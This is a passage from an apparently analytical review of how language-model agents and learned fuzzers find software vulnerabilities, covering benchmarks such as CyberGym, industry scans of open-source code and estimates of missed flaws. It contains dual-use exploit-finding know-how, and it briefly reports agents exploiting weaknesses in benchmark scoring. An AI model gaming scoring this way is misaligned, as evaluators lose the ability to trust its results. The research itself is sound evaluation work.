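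A single campaign needs much less computing time. It takes one day on a processor core, one day with access to a GPU and an extra hour to collect inputs. The first network in NEUZZ trained in 52 to 108 seconds, depending on the program, while the more complex MTFuzz network took 2 to 23 minutes. Several campaigns could probably share one GPU, because each uses it for only part of the time.

Giving every fuzzer the same number of hours still favours the learning fuzzers slightly, because they use a GPU as well as a processor. For someone with a fixed budget, a fairer test would give AFL extra processor time that costs as much as the GPU. NEUZZ's average lead of 10.5% might disappear in such a test.

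### Language models that write harnesses and inputs

Before any of these fuzzers can test a library, somebody has to write a harness, also called a fuzz driver. This is a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test. A harness for an image library might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct image *img = image_new();
    if (img && image_decode(img, data, size) == 0)
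        image_rotate(img, 90);
    image_free(img);
    return 0;
}
```

The harness has to use the library correctly. For example, if `image_decode` requires an object from `image_new` and the harness never calls `image_new`, the program may crash because of the harness rather than a flaw in the library. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) identifies such setup steps as a major difficulty, because projects rarely document them.

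General-purpose language models can write harnesses without training on the target program. The 2025 study examined existing tools that do this on 29 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, then tested an improved method on 243 functions. In one-hour runs, more than 78% of the harnesses increased coverage of the function they targeted. The method found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

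The coverage result may overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar code, because OSS-Fuzz harnesses are public and could have been in their training data. The new vulnerabilities are stronger evidence of practical value, because no model could have memorised them from public reports. Maintainers have also accepted harnesses written by language models. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) notes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen, another tool that uses these models, has contributed harnesses to open-source projects.

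Transfer is easier here than in vulnerability detection because tools can check the model's work against the target program. They can test whether a harness compiles and measure whether it reaches new code. PromptFuzz, for example, runs each harness and uses the coverage to decide which functions the next one should call. If a harness breaks a project's rules, the model can often correct it and try again, whereas a function-level detector gets no such feedback when it mislabels a function.

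Language models can also supply some of what NEUZZ tries to learn about inputs. Fuzz4All gives a model the documentation of a programming language and has it write test programs for compilers. Other systems use descriptions of a file format to create seeds. *Fuzzing with Agents?* studies agents that write input generators (programs that produce many inputs in the right format) and tests whether coverage feedback helps improve them. A generator for the earlier parsing example could set `in[4] + in[5]` to 100 directly, because the agent can read that condition in the source code, while NEUZZ has to infer which bytes matter from thousands of runs.

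Ordinary harnesses detect crashes but not wrong answers. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to add metamorphic checks, which compare the results of related operations. For example, rotating an image by 90 degrees four times should give back the original. The method produced 6,228 valid harnesses with such checks, starting from one OSS-Fuzz harness for each of ten projects. But a valid harness can still include a check that the library was never meant to pass. If an image format loses detail with each save, a check that requires a saved and reloaded image to match the original will fail even though the code is correct. Writing a sound check requires knowledge of what each project guarantees, and a run without crashes cannot confirm that the check matches those guarantees.

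## Benchmarks of general-purpose language models on whole repositories

A language model that writes a fuzzing harness can run it and fix any errors. Similarly, a model working as an agent, with access to the repository and a copy of the program, can run the program to check whether a suspected vulnerability is real. It can also fetch context that a function-level detector never receives, such as a function's callers.

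*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such search by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model had a short description of a flaw in `ReadMNGImage`, a function that reads animated images. The function mishandled the file's `mng_LOOP` chunk if the chunk was shorter than five bytes. GPT-4.1 searched the source code for those names, worked out the layout of the chunk and found a sample image among the project's test files. It then built a malformed image, which had no effect. When GPT-4.1 added one more byte to the image, the program read past the end of a buffer and crashed.

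The crash came from a sanitizer, a set of compiler-added checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. If an agent's analysis of an unfamiliar program is wrong, the input it builds usually won't cause a crash, and the agent can try something else. The agent can do this without being trained on labelled flaws from the target program.

### Reproducing a described flaw

The CyberGym benchmark contains 1,507 past flaws, all from OSS-Fuzz, in 188 open-source projects, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL and QEMU. The median codebase has about 387,000 lines. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code from before the fix, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw (median 24 words). To succeed, the agent must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

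In the original tests, the best model without extended reasoning was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded in 17.9% of tasks. With extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 22.0% of a sample of 300 tasks. Three models fine-tuned to fix ordinary software bugs succeeded in at most 2.0% of tasks, so their bug-fixing skill did not carry over to these tasks.

Scores then rose quickly. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity results in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the test now has a noisy practical ceiling. It suggests that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than better security work.

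The descriptions make the task much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them from the developers' notes on each fix, and left out flaws whose notes did not give a rough location and cause. The agent therefore starts with information that normally exists only after someone has found and understood the flaw. GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in about 9.4% of tasks with the description and 3.5% without it.

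The benchmark also covers only flaws that a fuzzer has triggered and a sanitizer can detect, nearly all of them memory errors in C and C++. It leaves out flaws such as a missing permission check, which would not crash the program.

### Finding a flaw without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the harder task, using 920 past flaws from 139 projects. Given only the code and the tools to build it, the agent has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write a fix that leaves the project's own tests passing. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row of the table below, $10.

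| Model | Caused a crash | Also fixed it and passed the tests | Fix also stopped the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Even with no cost limit, Opus 4.6 found and fixed the intended flaw in only 26.2% of these tasks, whereas it reproduced 67% of the described flaws in CyberGym. CyberGym uses a different set of flaws and does not require a fix. Fixing was the easier part, since models given an input that triggered the flaw and a log of the crash wrote a successful fix in 83% to 87% of tasks.

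The last column understates the agents' ability, because an old version of a program may have several flaws and an agent can stop after finding any one of them. The middle column may be too high. The 920 tasks come from 139 projects, so an agent could find the same easy flaw in several versions of one program and get credit each time. Some fixes also just added a check where the program crashed, without repairing the underlying mistake.

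The scores depend heavily on the budget. Opus 4.5 completed the first three steps in 0.4% of tasks with a $1 limit, 19.2% with a $10 limit and 34.1% with no cost limit. The paper describes diminishing returns from extra time, but Opus 4.5's score rose 9.3 points in the second half-hour and 10.9 in the third. A low score at a fixed budget may therefore mean only that the search stopped too early.

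Newer models do well on another benchmark of finding and patching bugs, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026). On 5 November, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. Muse Wonder cost $3.66 per test, compared with $1.34 for GPT-6 Sol. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the tasks differ.

A team scanning its own code would also want to know how many false reports it would have to read. CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E do not measure this, and depthfirst recommends that future benchmarks measure it.

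### Reading a repository without running it

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, tested the advantage of reading more code separately from that of running the program. They collected 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched Python functions and gave each model either a function alone or a function with read-only access to its repository.

One of the vulnerable functions calls `require_permission(identity, "publish")` before publishing a draft document. Similar functions elsewhere in the repository also pass the draft to this check. Without the draft, the check tests only whether the user may publish in general, and the default rule allows anyone to do that, so a user could publish somebody else's draft. The function doesn't show the default rule, so the check looks adequate when the function is read alone.

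In DREA, a strong model forms a theory about the flaw and sends questions to a smaller model, which searches the repository and returns its findings. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 100, in which the system labelled both versions correctly or both incorrectly. In the remaining pairs, it gave both versions the same label.

| Main model | Function only: both right | Function only: both wrong | With repository: both right | With repository: both wrong |
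|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 12 | 42 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 | 15 | 34 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 4 | 30 | 5 |

With access to the repository, DeepSeek distinguished more pairs and was right about a larger share of them (42 of 49, up from 19 of 31). GPT-5.2 was already right about 21 of the 25 pairs it distinguished without the repository. Access mainly helped it distinguish more pairs, and its accuracy on them hardly changed.

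However, access to the repository was not enough on its own. When DeepSeek searched the repository itself instead of delegating the search, it got both versions right in only 24 pairs and flagged 64% of the patched functions as vulnerable. Sun and Meng suspect that it had to read too much raw code. This is unconfirmed because DREA also used a second model, which could explain the difference.

Many correct labels had wrong explanations. With repository access, DeepSeek flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions, but its explanation matched the documented flaw in only 36. Without access, it flagged 39 and explained 23 of them correctly. Access added 41 detections but only 13 correct explanations. GPT-4.1 judged the explanations, and on a sample of 50, two human experts agreed with its judgments 96% and 94% of the time.

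This test counted an explanation as wrong if it described a different flaw, even a plausible one. A developer who receives the wrong explanation may fix the wrong thing. DREA could not run code, so it could not test whether the attack it described would work.

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also limits agents to reading. The benchmark has 184 published security advisories from 23 popular repositories. The agent receives the text of an advisory, which describes the kind of flaw to look for. It must then find where an attacker's request enters the program and where the damage occurs, each to within five lines.

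The best of nine combinations of model and agent software, DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in OpenHands, succeeded on seven of the 31 hardest advisories (22.6%). The same model succeeded on only three when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With so few cases, some of that difference could be due to chance.

These low scores partly reflect strict marking. In about 30% of the failures, the agent found at least one of the right files but neither of the right lines. But even when told where the attack entered, the best combination located only 30% of the lines where the attack did damage.

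Ji and colleagues tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Qwen on the hard cases, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their results do not conflict with the high CyberGym scores, which came from stronger models that could also run the program.

### False alarms on current projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two general-purpose agents with five specialised systems built around language models and four traditional analysis tools. They measured how many of 265 known flaws each tool found, then ran the tools on current versions of 24 open-source projects or large parts of them. In each test, the agents searched for a particular type of weakness.

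The table compares the agents with CodeQL, a traditional tool that applies rules written by experts. The totals for current projects combine the published results for C, C++ and Java.

| | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known C and C++ flaws found | 66 of 110 | 65 of 110 | 15 of 110 |
| Known Java flaws found | 99 of 155 | 127 of 155 | 22 of 155 |
| Warnings on current projects | 44 | 131 | 6,874 |
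| False alarms | 9 (20%) | 103 (79%) | 704 of 829 sampled (85%) |
| Average time per project | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Average model fees per project | $5.38 | $9.67 | None |

Codex raised far fewer false alarms than Claude Code. It also made 32 tool calls per warning, compared with Claude Code's 21, which suggests that it checked possible flaws more thoroughly. But nobody knows how many flaws the current projects contain, so Codex may have missed many.

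The researchers also used Codex to label which warnings were false, including its own. They checked 621 of these labels by hand and found 94% correct. They sampled up to ten warnings from each tool on each repository, so the check should have covered most of Codex's own warnings.

Agents, like older tools, had trouble with project-specific functions. In one case, a Linux function allocated memory with `nlmsg_new` and failed to release it after an error. Both agents searched the 17,000-line file for functions that allocate memory, but neither recognised `nlmsg_new` as one of them. A detector that has never encountered PostgreSQL's `palloc` has the same problem.

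Li and colleagues then gave four tools a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory. The table shows how many of 50 known memory leaks each found:

| Tool | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit, a specialised system using GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |

Only the list changed, so this result is unusually direct evidence that unfamiliar names and conventions cause missed flaws. It also suggests a remedy that takes less effort than retraining, though someone has to write the list. The researchers supplied perfect lists, and a list written by a model or a busy developer might help less.

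Project conventions also cause false alarms. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia program, and 4,827 of them came from functions that the project guarantees will never return `NULL`. CodeQL's rule required every caller to check for `NULL`.

Claude Code made a subtler mistake in the Linux kernel. It reported a memory leak in a function that returned early after an error, but the function's caller released the memory. The agent could have opened the caller, but it didn't use that code to rule out the leak. Failure to follow code across functions caused 19% of Claude Code's false alarms. Another 42% came from treating harmless code as relevant to security, for example by misreading what a function does.

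Li and colleagues warn that language-model systems are expensive, but the most expensive ones were specialised. The original version of RepoAudit, with Claude Sonnet 3.5, used up to 225 million input tokens and cost up to $1,248 on one project, while Codex averaged about two million input tokens. LLMDFA, another specialised system, took up to 77 hours. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found only two of the 110 known C and C++ flaws, while Codex found 66. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to RepoAudit's rigid sequence of steps.

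### Whether the program is new to the model

These projects are public, so a high score may partly reflect code, flaws and fixes that the model remembers from training.

Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested for this by comparing flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended:

| Model | Test | Success on earlier flaws | Success on later flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
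| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | CyberGym | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% |

Four of the six models did slightly better on later flaws, which they could not have learned from published reports. Neither team found a statistically significant difference for any model, but the samples of later flaws were small, so these tests could miss a fairly large effect. For example, GPT-4.1 solved eight of 142 later tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its drop runs from about zero to 8 percentage points. A drop of 8 points would be most of its score.

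The gap is much larger for a newer model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a version from 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when it ran into fewer of the test's limits.

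Memory of old flaws cannot explain Astra's 39% score, and could explain at most part of the 61-point drop. OpenAI notes that some of the newer flaws may not allow the required attack, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The newer flaws may also be harder for other reasons. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, so it could not have remembered them from a public report.

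A test based on dates controls for a model's earlier exposure to the flaw, but much less for its exposure to the program. A flaw announced in V8 in July 2026 may be in years-old code that was in the model's training data. A cross-project test would still count V8 as a training project. The same applies to the current projects that Li and colleagues scanned. They chose 21 of the 24 code versions from after the models' reported training cut-offs, but most of these projects had been public for years.

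VulnGym's dates are a weaker safeguard against testing models on advisories they saw in training. The advisories appeared between November 2025 and April 2026, and two of the tested models, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, came out in June 2026, so their training data could include some of them.

Benchmarks can also keep a model from relying on remembered flaws by planting new ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other analysis tools, and ran them on modified versions of real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The scoring penalised inaccurate submissions, so the teams had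 a reason to confirm a flaw before reporting it.

The planted flaws were new, but they were in familiar programs and may be easier to find than natural ones. The systems' fuzzers and other tools also contributed, so the result does not measure the language models alone.

Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in current software. They ran GPT-5 on 431 projects without giving it descriptions of any flaws, and it found 22 that were previously unknown. GPT-5 could not have copied these from published fixes, but its training data may still have included much of the projects' code.

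An agent can also come across the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs of past agent tests and found cases of this, which it calls solution contamination. It also found agents that exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Li and colleagues turned off internet search to guard against solution contamination.

CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E, VulnGym, DREA and the project-scale study all used public projects, so the size of the effect on an unfamiliar program remains unknown. Measuring it would require a private codebase with known flaws that no model had trained on, and public programs of similar size and difficulty to compare it with. A useful intermediate test would be to rename a public project's functions, reorganise its files and check whether the agent's success rate fell.

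### Why function-level scores stay low while agents do well

In 2025, Lu and Lagaisse found that the best of eight trained detectors had an F1 score of 8.7% on recent Linux and Chromium flaws. By 2026, agents were reproducing more than 80% of the flaws in CyberGym. Much of this difference arises because the two tests use different tasks.

A function-level detector must classify every function and is penalized for each error, whereas a CyberGym agent can fail many times without penalty and needs only one input that works. Suppose a model identifies 30 possible flaws in a program, each with a 5% chance of being real. If it reported them all, the list would contain on average 1.5 real flaws and 28.5 false alarms. If an agent could test each one reliably, and the possible flaws were independent, the same poor guesses would give it a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of confirming at least one flaw, and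 it would report no false alarms.

The benefit depends on having a reliable test. A sanitizer provides one for many memory errors but not for the missing permission check in the DREA example. Claude Code's 79% false-alarm rate on current projects shows that an agent with tools can still report suspicions it has not properly tested.

The inputs also differ. In Sun and Meng's experiment, repository access raised the number of pairs that GPT-5.2 judged correctly from 21 to 30, without any code being run. This gain is far too small to explain the gap between function-level detectors and the best agents.

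The models are also very different. Most function-level detectors started from small code models and learned from a few thousand labelled flaws, while general-purpose models have trained on far more code, along with documentation and discussions of how software fails. Even when given only the function, GPT-5.2 was right in 21 of the 25 pairs it told apart. The CodeBERT detector that Ievtushenko and colleagues tested on left-out projects was right in 28 of 51. The two tests used different languages and flaws, and GPT-5.2 may have trained on some of the fixes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

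RepoAudit made only two detections with GPT-5.4, so a strong model does not guarantee a strong result. The best agents have broad training, can choose what to read, and have a way to check their answers. These benchmarks rarely change one of those factors at a time, so their results cannot isolate how much each contributes.

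## Reports from scanning real software

In 2026, AI companies ran their models on current software as well as on benchmarks, and sent the results to the software's maintainers. A confirmed new flaw is direct evidence of transfer, because the model found a real mistake in a program that nobody had fine-tuned it on.

In an early example from February, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

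### Anthropic's scans of open-source projects

On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the results of six months of scanning at over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the public dashboard run by Anthropic had these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
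| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Candidates rose by almost 9,000 in less than a month, while reviewed findings rose by only a few hundred.

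The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, whereas LineVul, the function-level detector, had a precision of 1% when it scanned whole programs in the Real-Vul test. The 94.2% rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of critical and high severity. The share of all candidates that are valid could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is false, to 99%, if every one is real.

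"Valid" also covers flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic's total for reports sent to maintainers was lower in November than in October because the company discovered that many of them duplicated its other findings and stopped counting the duplicates.

Patch counts are a stricter measure, since a maintainer has to agree that something needs fixing. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by 2 November, but this understates how many are real, because writing and releasing a patch takes time. Most candidates had not reached a maintainer. VulnCheck calculated that 9.8% had reached one five months into Project Glasswing, the programme behind these scans, and the share was about 13% based on the November totals.

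Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings straight to projects that ask for them, without waiting for human review. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version's scans of 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

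One of the 97 findings was invalid, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of false findings runs up to about 6%. Even that upper limit is far below the 79% false-alarm rate that Li and colleagues measured for Claude Code on current projects, though the two tests differ in almost every respect. All 97 findings were serious, so the check does not measure the scanner's accuracy on minor flaws. Anthropic also warns that reports can overstate severity or misstate a project's security assumptions, much as a detector can be wrong about PostgreSQL's memory rules.

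The flaws are varied. On 2 November, Anthropic listed about 95 public CVE records from its scans, for programs including Linux, LibreOffice, OpenSSL and FreeRDP. Most describe memory errors, but more than a quarter describe other mistakes, such as accepting forged certificates or letting users skip a login. A sanitizer would not catch most of these other mistakes. One record describes a high-severity flaw that Claude found in the PostgreSQL code that handles new connections. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes another set of results, which covers 25 projects and includes protections that had silently stopped working.

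### The Linux kernel and PHP

OpenAI concentrated on one very large program, the Linux kernel. *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in a single run, the company's system confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and wrote patches for them. The model fees were $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

Leong (2026) describes the system in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Scout agents choose parts of the kernel to examine, and analyst agents look for suspicious code there. Other agents then try to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, so the system can discard any they cannot reproduce. They reproduced 1,724 flaws. Another group of agents tested whether an attacker could use these flaws and confirmed the 948 cases. Agents also drafted patches for people to review, so a drafted patch is not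 yet a fix in Linux.

The model was GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had tuned for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced only 166 working exploits with the same tools, so the tools do not explain the improvement. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was an older general model without the security tuning, the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

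It also gives a rare measure of how much a capable model can miss. If both models searched the same kernel code, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to exploit at least 782 flaws, though it may have found some of them. Nobody knows how many flaws GPT-6 Cyber missed.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If the model had no access to those discussions, finding these flaws is still good evidence of its ability, but it adds less to the kernel's security than finding unknown ones.

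The best-known discovery of the year was in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of nearly 70% of websites. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) reports that researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two critical flaws. An attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password, and governments from the US to Japan urged companies to install a patch. OpenAI credits its model with a role in finding one of the two flaws.

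Both flaws had existed for decades, so many people had the chance to find them. The case shows that a general-purpose model can help find a serious flaw in heavily examined software. The success rate is unknown because OpenAI has not said how many other searches found nothing. It is also unclear how much of the work the researchers did.

### What maintainers received

Maintainers don't know how many failed attempts preceded the reports they receive, but they are well placed to judge whether a report is useful. In 2025, many of them thought AI-generated reports were a nuisance. Anthropic itself describes the reports maintainers used to receive from language models as "mostly slop" and links to a July 2025 post by Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the download tool curl.

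Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, gave Pogorelec a similar account in October 2026. Arapov called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said the ones from Anthropic, including raw model output, were as good as reports from people and sometimes better. Arapov found them especially useful when they came with a working exploit, because an engineer could then verify the flaw immediately.

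That is one maintainer's opinion, given in coverage of a product launch, but results from other projects support it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) notes that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 and that the Chrome team also reported a huge rise in fixes because of defects found by AI. In November, Bot Mutiny reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla had no reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own browser.

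Better reports have created a backlog for maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to projects that can keep up with reports of verified, serious flaws. The people who run the scans have backlogs too. In April, InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had several hundred kernel crashes he had not had time to validate, and was holding them back from the maintainers.

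Automatic checking reduces this burden. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, told other developers that a second AI system often filters out false positives when it fails to reproduce them. But a filter can also discard real flaws. OpenSSF advises developers to separate the search from the validation, because an agent that does both often dismisses real vulnerabilities. Maintainers never see the discarded flaws, so their accounts are better evidence about false alarms than about missed vulnerabilities.

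### Chosen targets and human help

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they report on and choose which results to publish. Patches and maintainers' severity ratings provide some outside evidence. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string computed from the full report, and changing even one word of the report would change the string. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the hash, so Anthropic can't rewrite a report unnoticed. The hashes don't reveal rejected candidates or projects in which a scan found nothing.

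The number of affected projects does not show how often scans succeed, either. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* put the number of open-source projects scanned at more than 1,000 in May. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects. The others may have had no flaws that Claude could find, or their candidate flaws may still have been waiting for review.

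The companies also chose their targets selectively. OSS Scanner accepts established projects that are important to security, preferably ones that handle untrusted input or that many other programs depend on, and usually turns down brand-new projects. This makes sense for a free service with limited capacity, but it biases the evidence in two opposite ways. Popular projects have had more reviewers and more fuzzing, so their remaining flaws may be harder to find. Their code, like that of the public benchmarks, is also more likely to have been in the model's training data, which may make those flaws easier for it to find.

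People also helped with some of the searches. In one project that OpenAI describes, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits set the objectives and refined the prompts for a fuzzing system built around GPT-5.5-Cyber. With limited guidance, the model then made useful choices about which parts of a program to test and which candidates to drop. The setup took less than a day, and the engineers estimated that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. A second system collects past CVEs, extracts their patterns and searches other code for related flaws. Unlike fine-tuning, which changes the model, this system uses known flaws to guide a search.

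Maintainers who join OSS Scanner can also provide instructions on which inputs an attacker might control, what to test and how to rate severity. Li and colleagues found that agents detected more leaks when given a list of a project's memory functions, so such instructions may improve results without retraining. However, the instructions also make it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the model.

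### Three models on the same code

Nobody knows how many flaws a current program contains, so nobody can count the ones a scan missed. But if several models search the same code, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to how many they missed, because two searches that each found nearly every flaw would produce nearly the same list.

The security vendor Echo ran such a test, which Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes. Echo gave three models the same version of three widely used open-source projects and the same search tools. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, unreachable code and documented behaviour, which left 121 distinct potential issues:

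| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three | 1 |

Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one of the projects. GLM-5.3 found validated issues that the other two missed, although its search cost $22, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Mythos.

The models also disagreed about what counts as a flaw. On one issue, GLM-5.3 gave the highest severity rating, critical, and Mythos gave the next highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed the issue because the project's documentation describes that behaviour. Echo then tested the issue and gave it a low rating. A model can evidently read the right code in an unfamiliar project and still misjudge what its developers intended.

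### Estimating what all three missed

Ecologists have the same problem when they use a few surveys to estimate how many species live in a forest. If most species turn up in only one survey, there are probably many more that no survey recorded. A standard formula for this, the Chao2 estimator, gives a rough lower bound on the total:

N ≥ D + ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Here D is the number of distinct species found, m is the number of surveys, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of species found in exactly one survey and exactly two. If each model counts as one survey, Echo's figures give

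N ≥ 121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) = 121 + 167 = 288

The three models together would then have missed at least 167 issues. They made 143 detections between them (100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1), or about 48 each, so the average model found at most about a sixth of the 288 issues.

The bound comes from comparing how many issues each outcome should produce. Suppose that each model has the same chance p of finding a particular issue, independently of the others, and that p varies from issue to issue. On average, the numbers of issues found by none, one and two of the models are

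Q₀ = Σ(1 − p)³, Q₁ = 3Σp(1 − p)², Q₂ = 3Σp²(1 − p)

where each sum runs over all the issues. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that Q₀ is at least Q₁² / (3Q₂), which is 167 here. The two sides are equal if every issue is equally hard to find. If some are much harder than others, the true number missed is higher.

Echo's three models do not fully satisfy these assumptions. Mythos found more than the others, and differences in overall ability push the estimate up, as does specialisation. If one model found all the memory errors and another found all the login flaws, their lists would barely overlap, and the formula would wrongly give a large number of missed issues. The estimate also depends heavily on the small number of shared findings. If 30 issues rather than 20 had been found by two models, the estimated number missed would drop from 167 to 111.

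There is a further doubt about how many of the 121 issues are real. Echo sent the 55 that the models had rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. The other 24 were not necessarily false, since some may only have been less serious. But a false alarm is more likely to come from one model than from two, so false issues would mostly inflate Q₁. The next table shows how the estimate changes if some of the 100 single-model issues are false and all the shared ones are real:

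| False issues among the 100 | Real issues found | Estimated total | Share found by an average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | 288 | 17% |
| 30 | 91 | 173 | 22% |
| 50 | 71 | 113 | 28% |

The estimated total depends heavily on how many reported issues are false, but the share found by an average model changes much less. Even if half of the issues reported by only one model were false, an average model would have missed more than 70% of all real issues. These shares are for one fairly limited search per model, and a longer search would probably find more.

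Echo concluded that different models find different flaws, and its researcher Yuval Saggie warned that a defender using one model might miss what an attacker finds with another. But chance could explain the results equally well. If there were 288 equally hard issues and each model had a one-in-six chance of finding any of them, the expected counts would be 100 issues found by one model, 20 by two and 1.3 by all three, almost exactly what Echo observed. In that case, three runs of the same model might overlap just as little. OpenSSF advises developers to repeat their scans because a single run will probably miss things that later runs would find. Running each model several times on the same code would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of model and how much from chance.

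## What retraining for each program costs

A detector fine-tuned on its target program no longer has to transfer, but the team has to obtain labelled flaws from that program, train and test the new model, and repeat all of this as the program changes. For a fuzzer such as NEUZZ, this takes little more than an hour of machine time, but a vulnerability detector needs examples that somebody has found and checked, and most projects have very few.

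### How many known flaws a project has

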